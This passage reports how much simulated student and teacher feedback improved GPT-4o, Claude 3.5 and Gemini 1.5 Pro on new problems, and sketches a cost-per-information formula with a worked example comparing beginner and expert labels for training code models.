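| Model solving new problems | No feedback | Simulated student | Simulated teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.7% | 42.0% | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 38.1% | 40.5% | 47.9% |
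| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.4% | 41.2% | 48.5% |

The teacher's feedback helped three to four times as much as the student's. But the simulated teacher could consult correct solutions and the student could not, so the gap may reflect access to the answer more than expertise. The models also received the feedback while working on a problem and were not trained on it. The researchers left out novices because they assumed novices had little useful feedback to give.

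Nobody seems to have spent the same budget on crowd labels and expert labels for the same programs, trained a code model on each set, and compared the results. Until somebody does, a developer can run a small trial. Both groups would judge about 200 programs, half of them wrong, with faults the developer already knows. If a label costs $c$, the cost of the information in it is roughly

$$\frac{c}{(d-f)^2}$$

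Suppose beginners charge $2.50 per verdict, catch 60% of wrong programs and reject 25% of correct ones, while experts charge $10, catch 85% and reject 10%. Dividing each price by the square of the difference between the two rates gives an adjusted cost of about $20 for beginners and $18 for experts. The experts are therefore slightly cheaper, although each of their labels costs four times as much. The developer should also check which wrong programs the beginners approved. If most beginners approved the same wrong programs, their adjusted cost is higher than $20, and collecting more of their labels would not reveal those kinds of fault.
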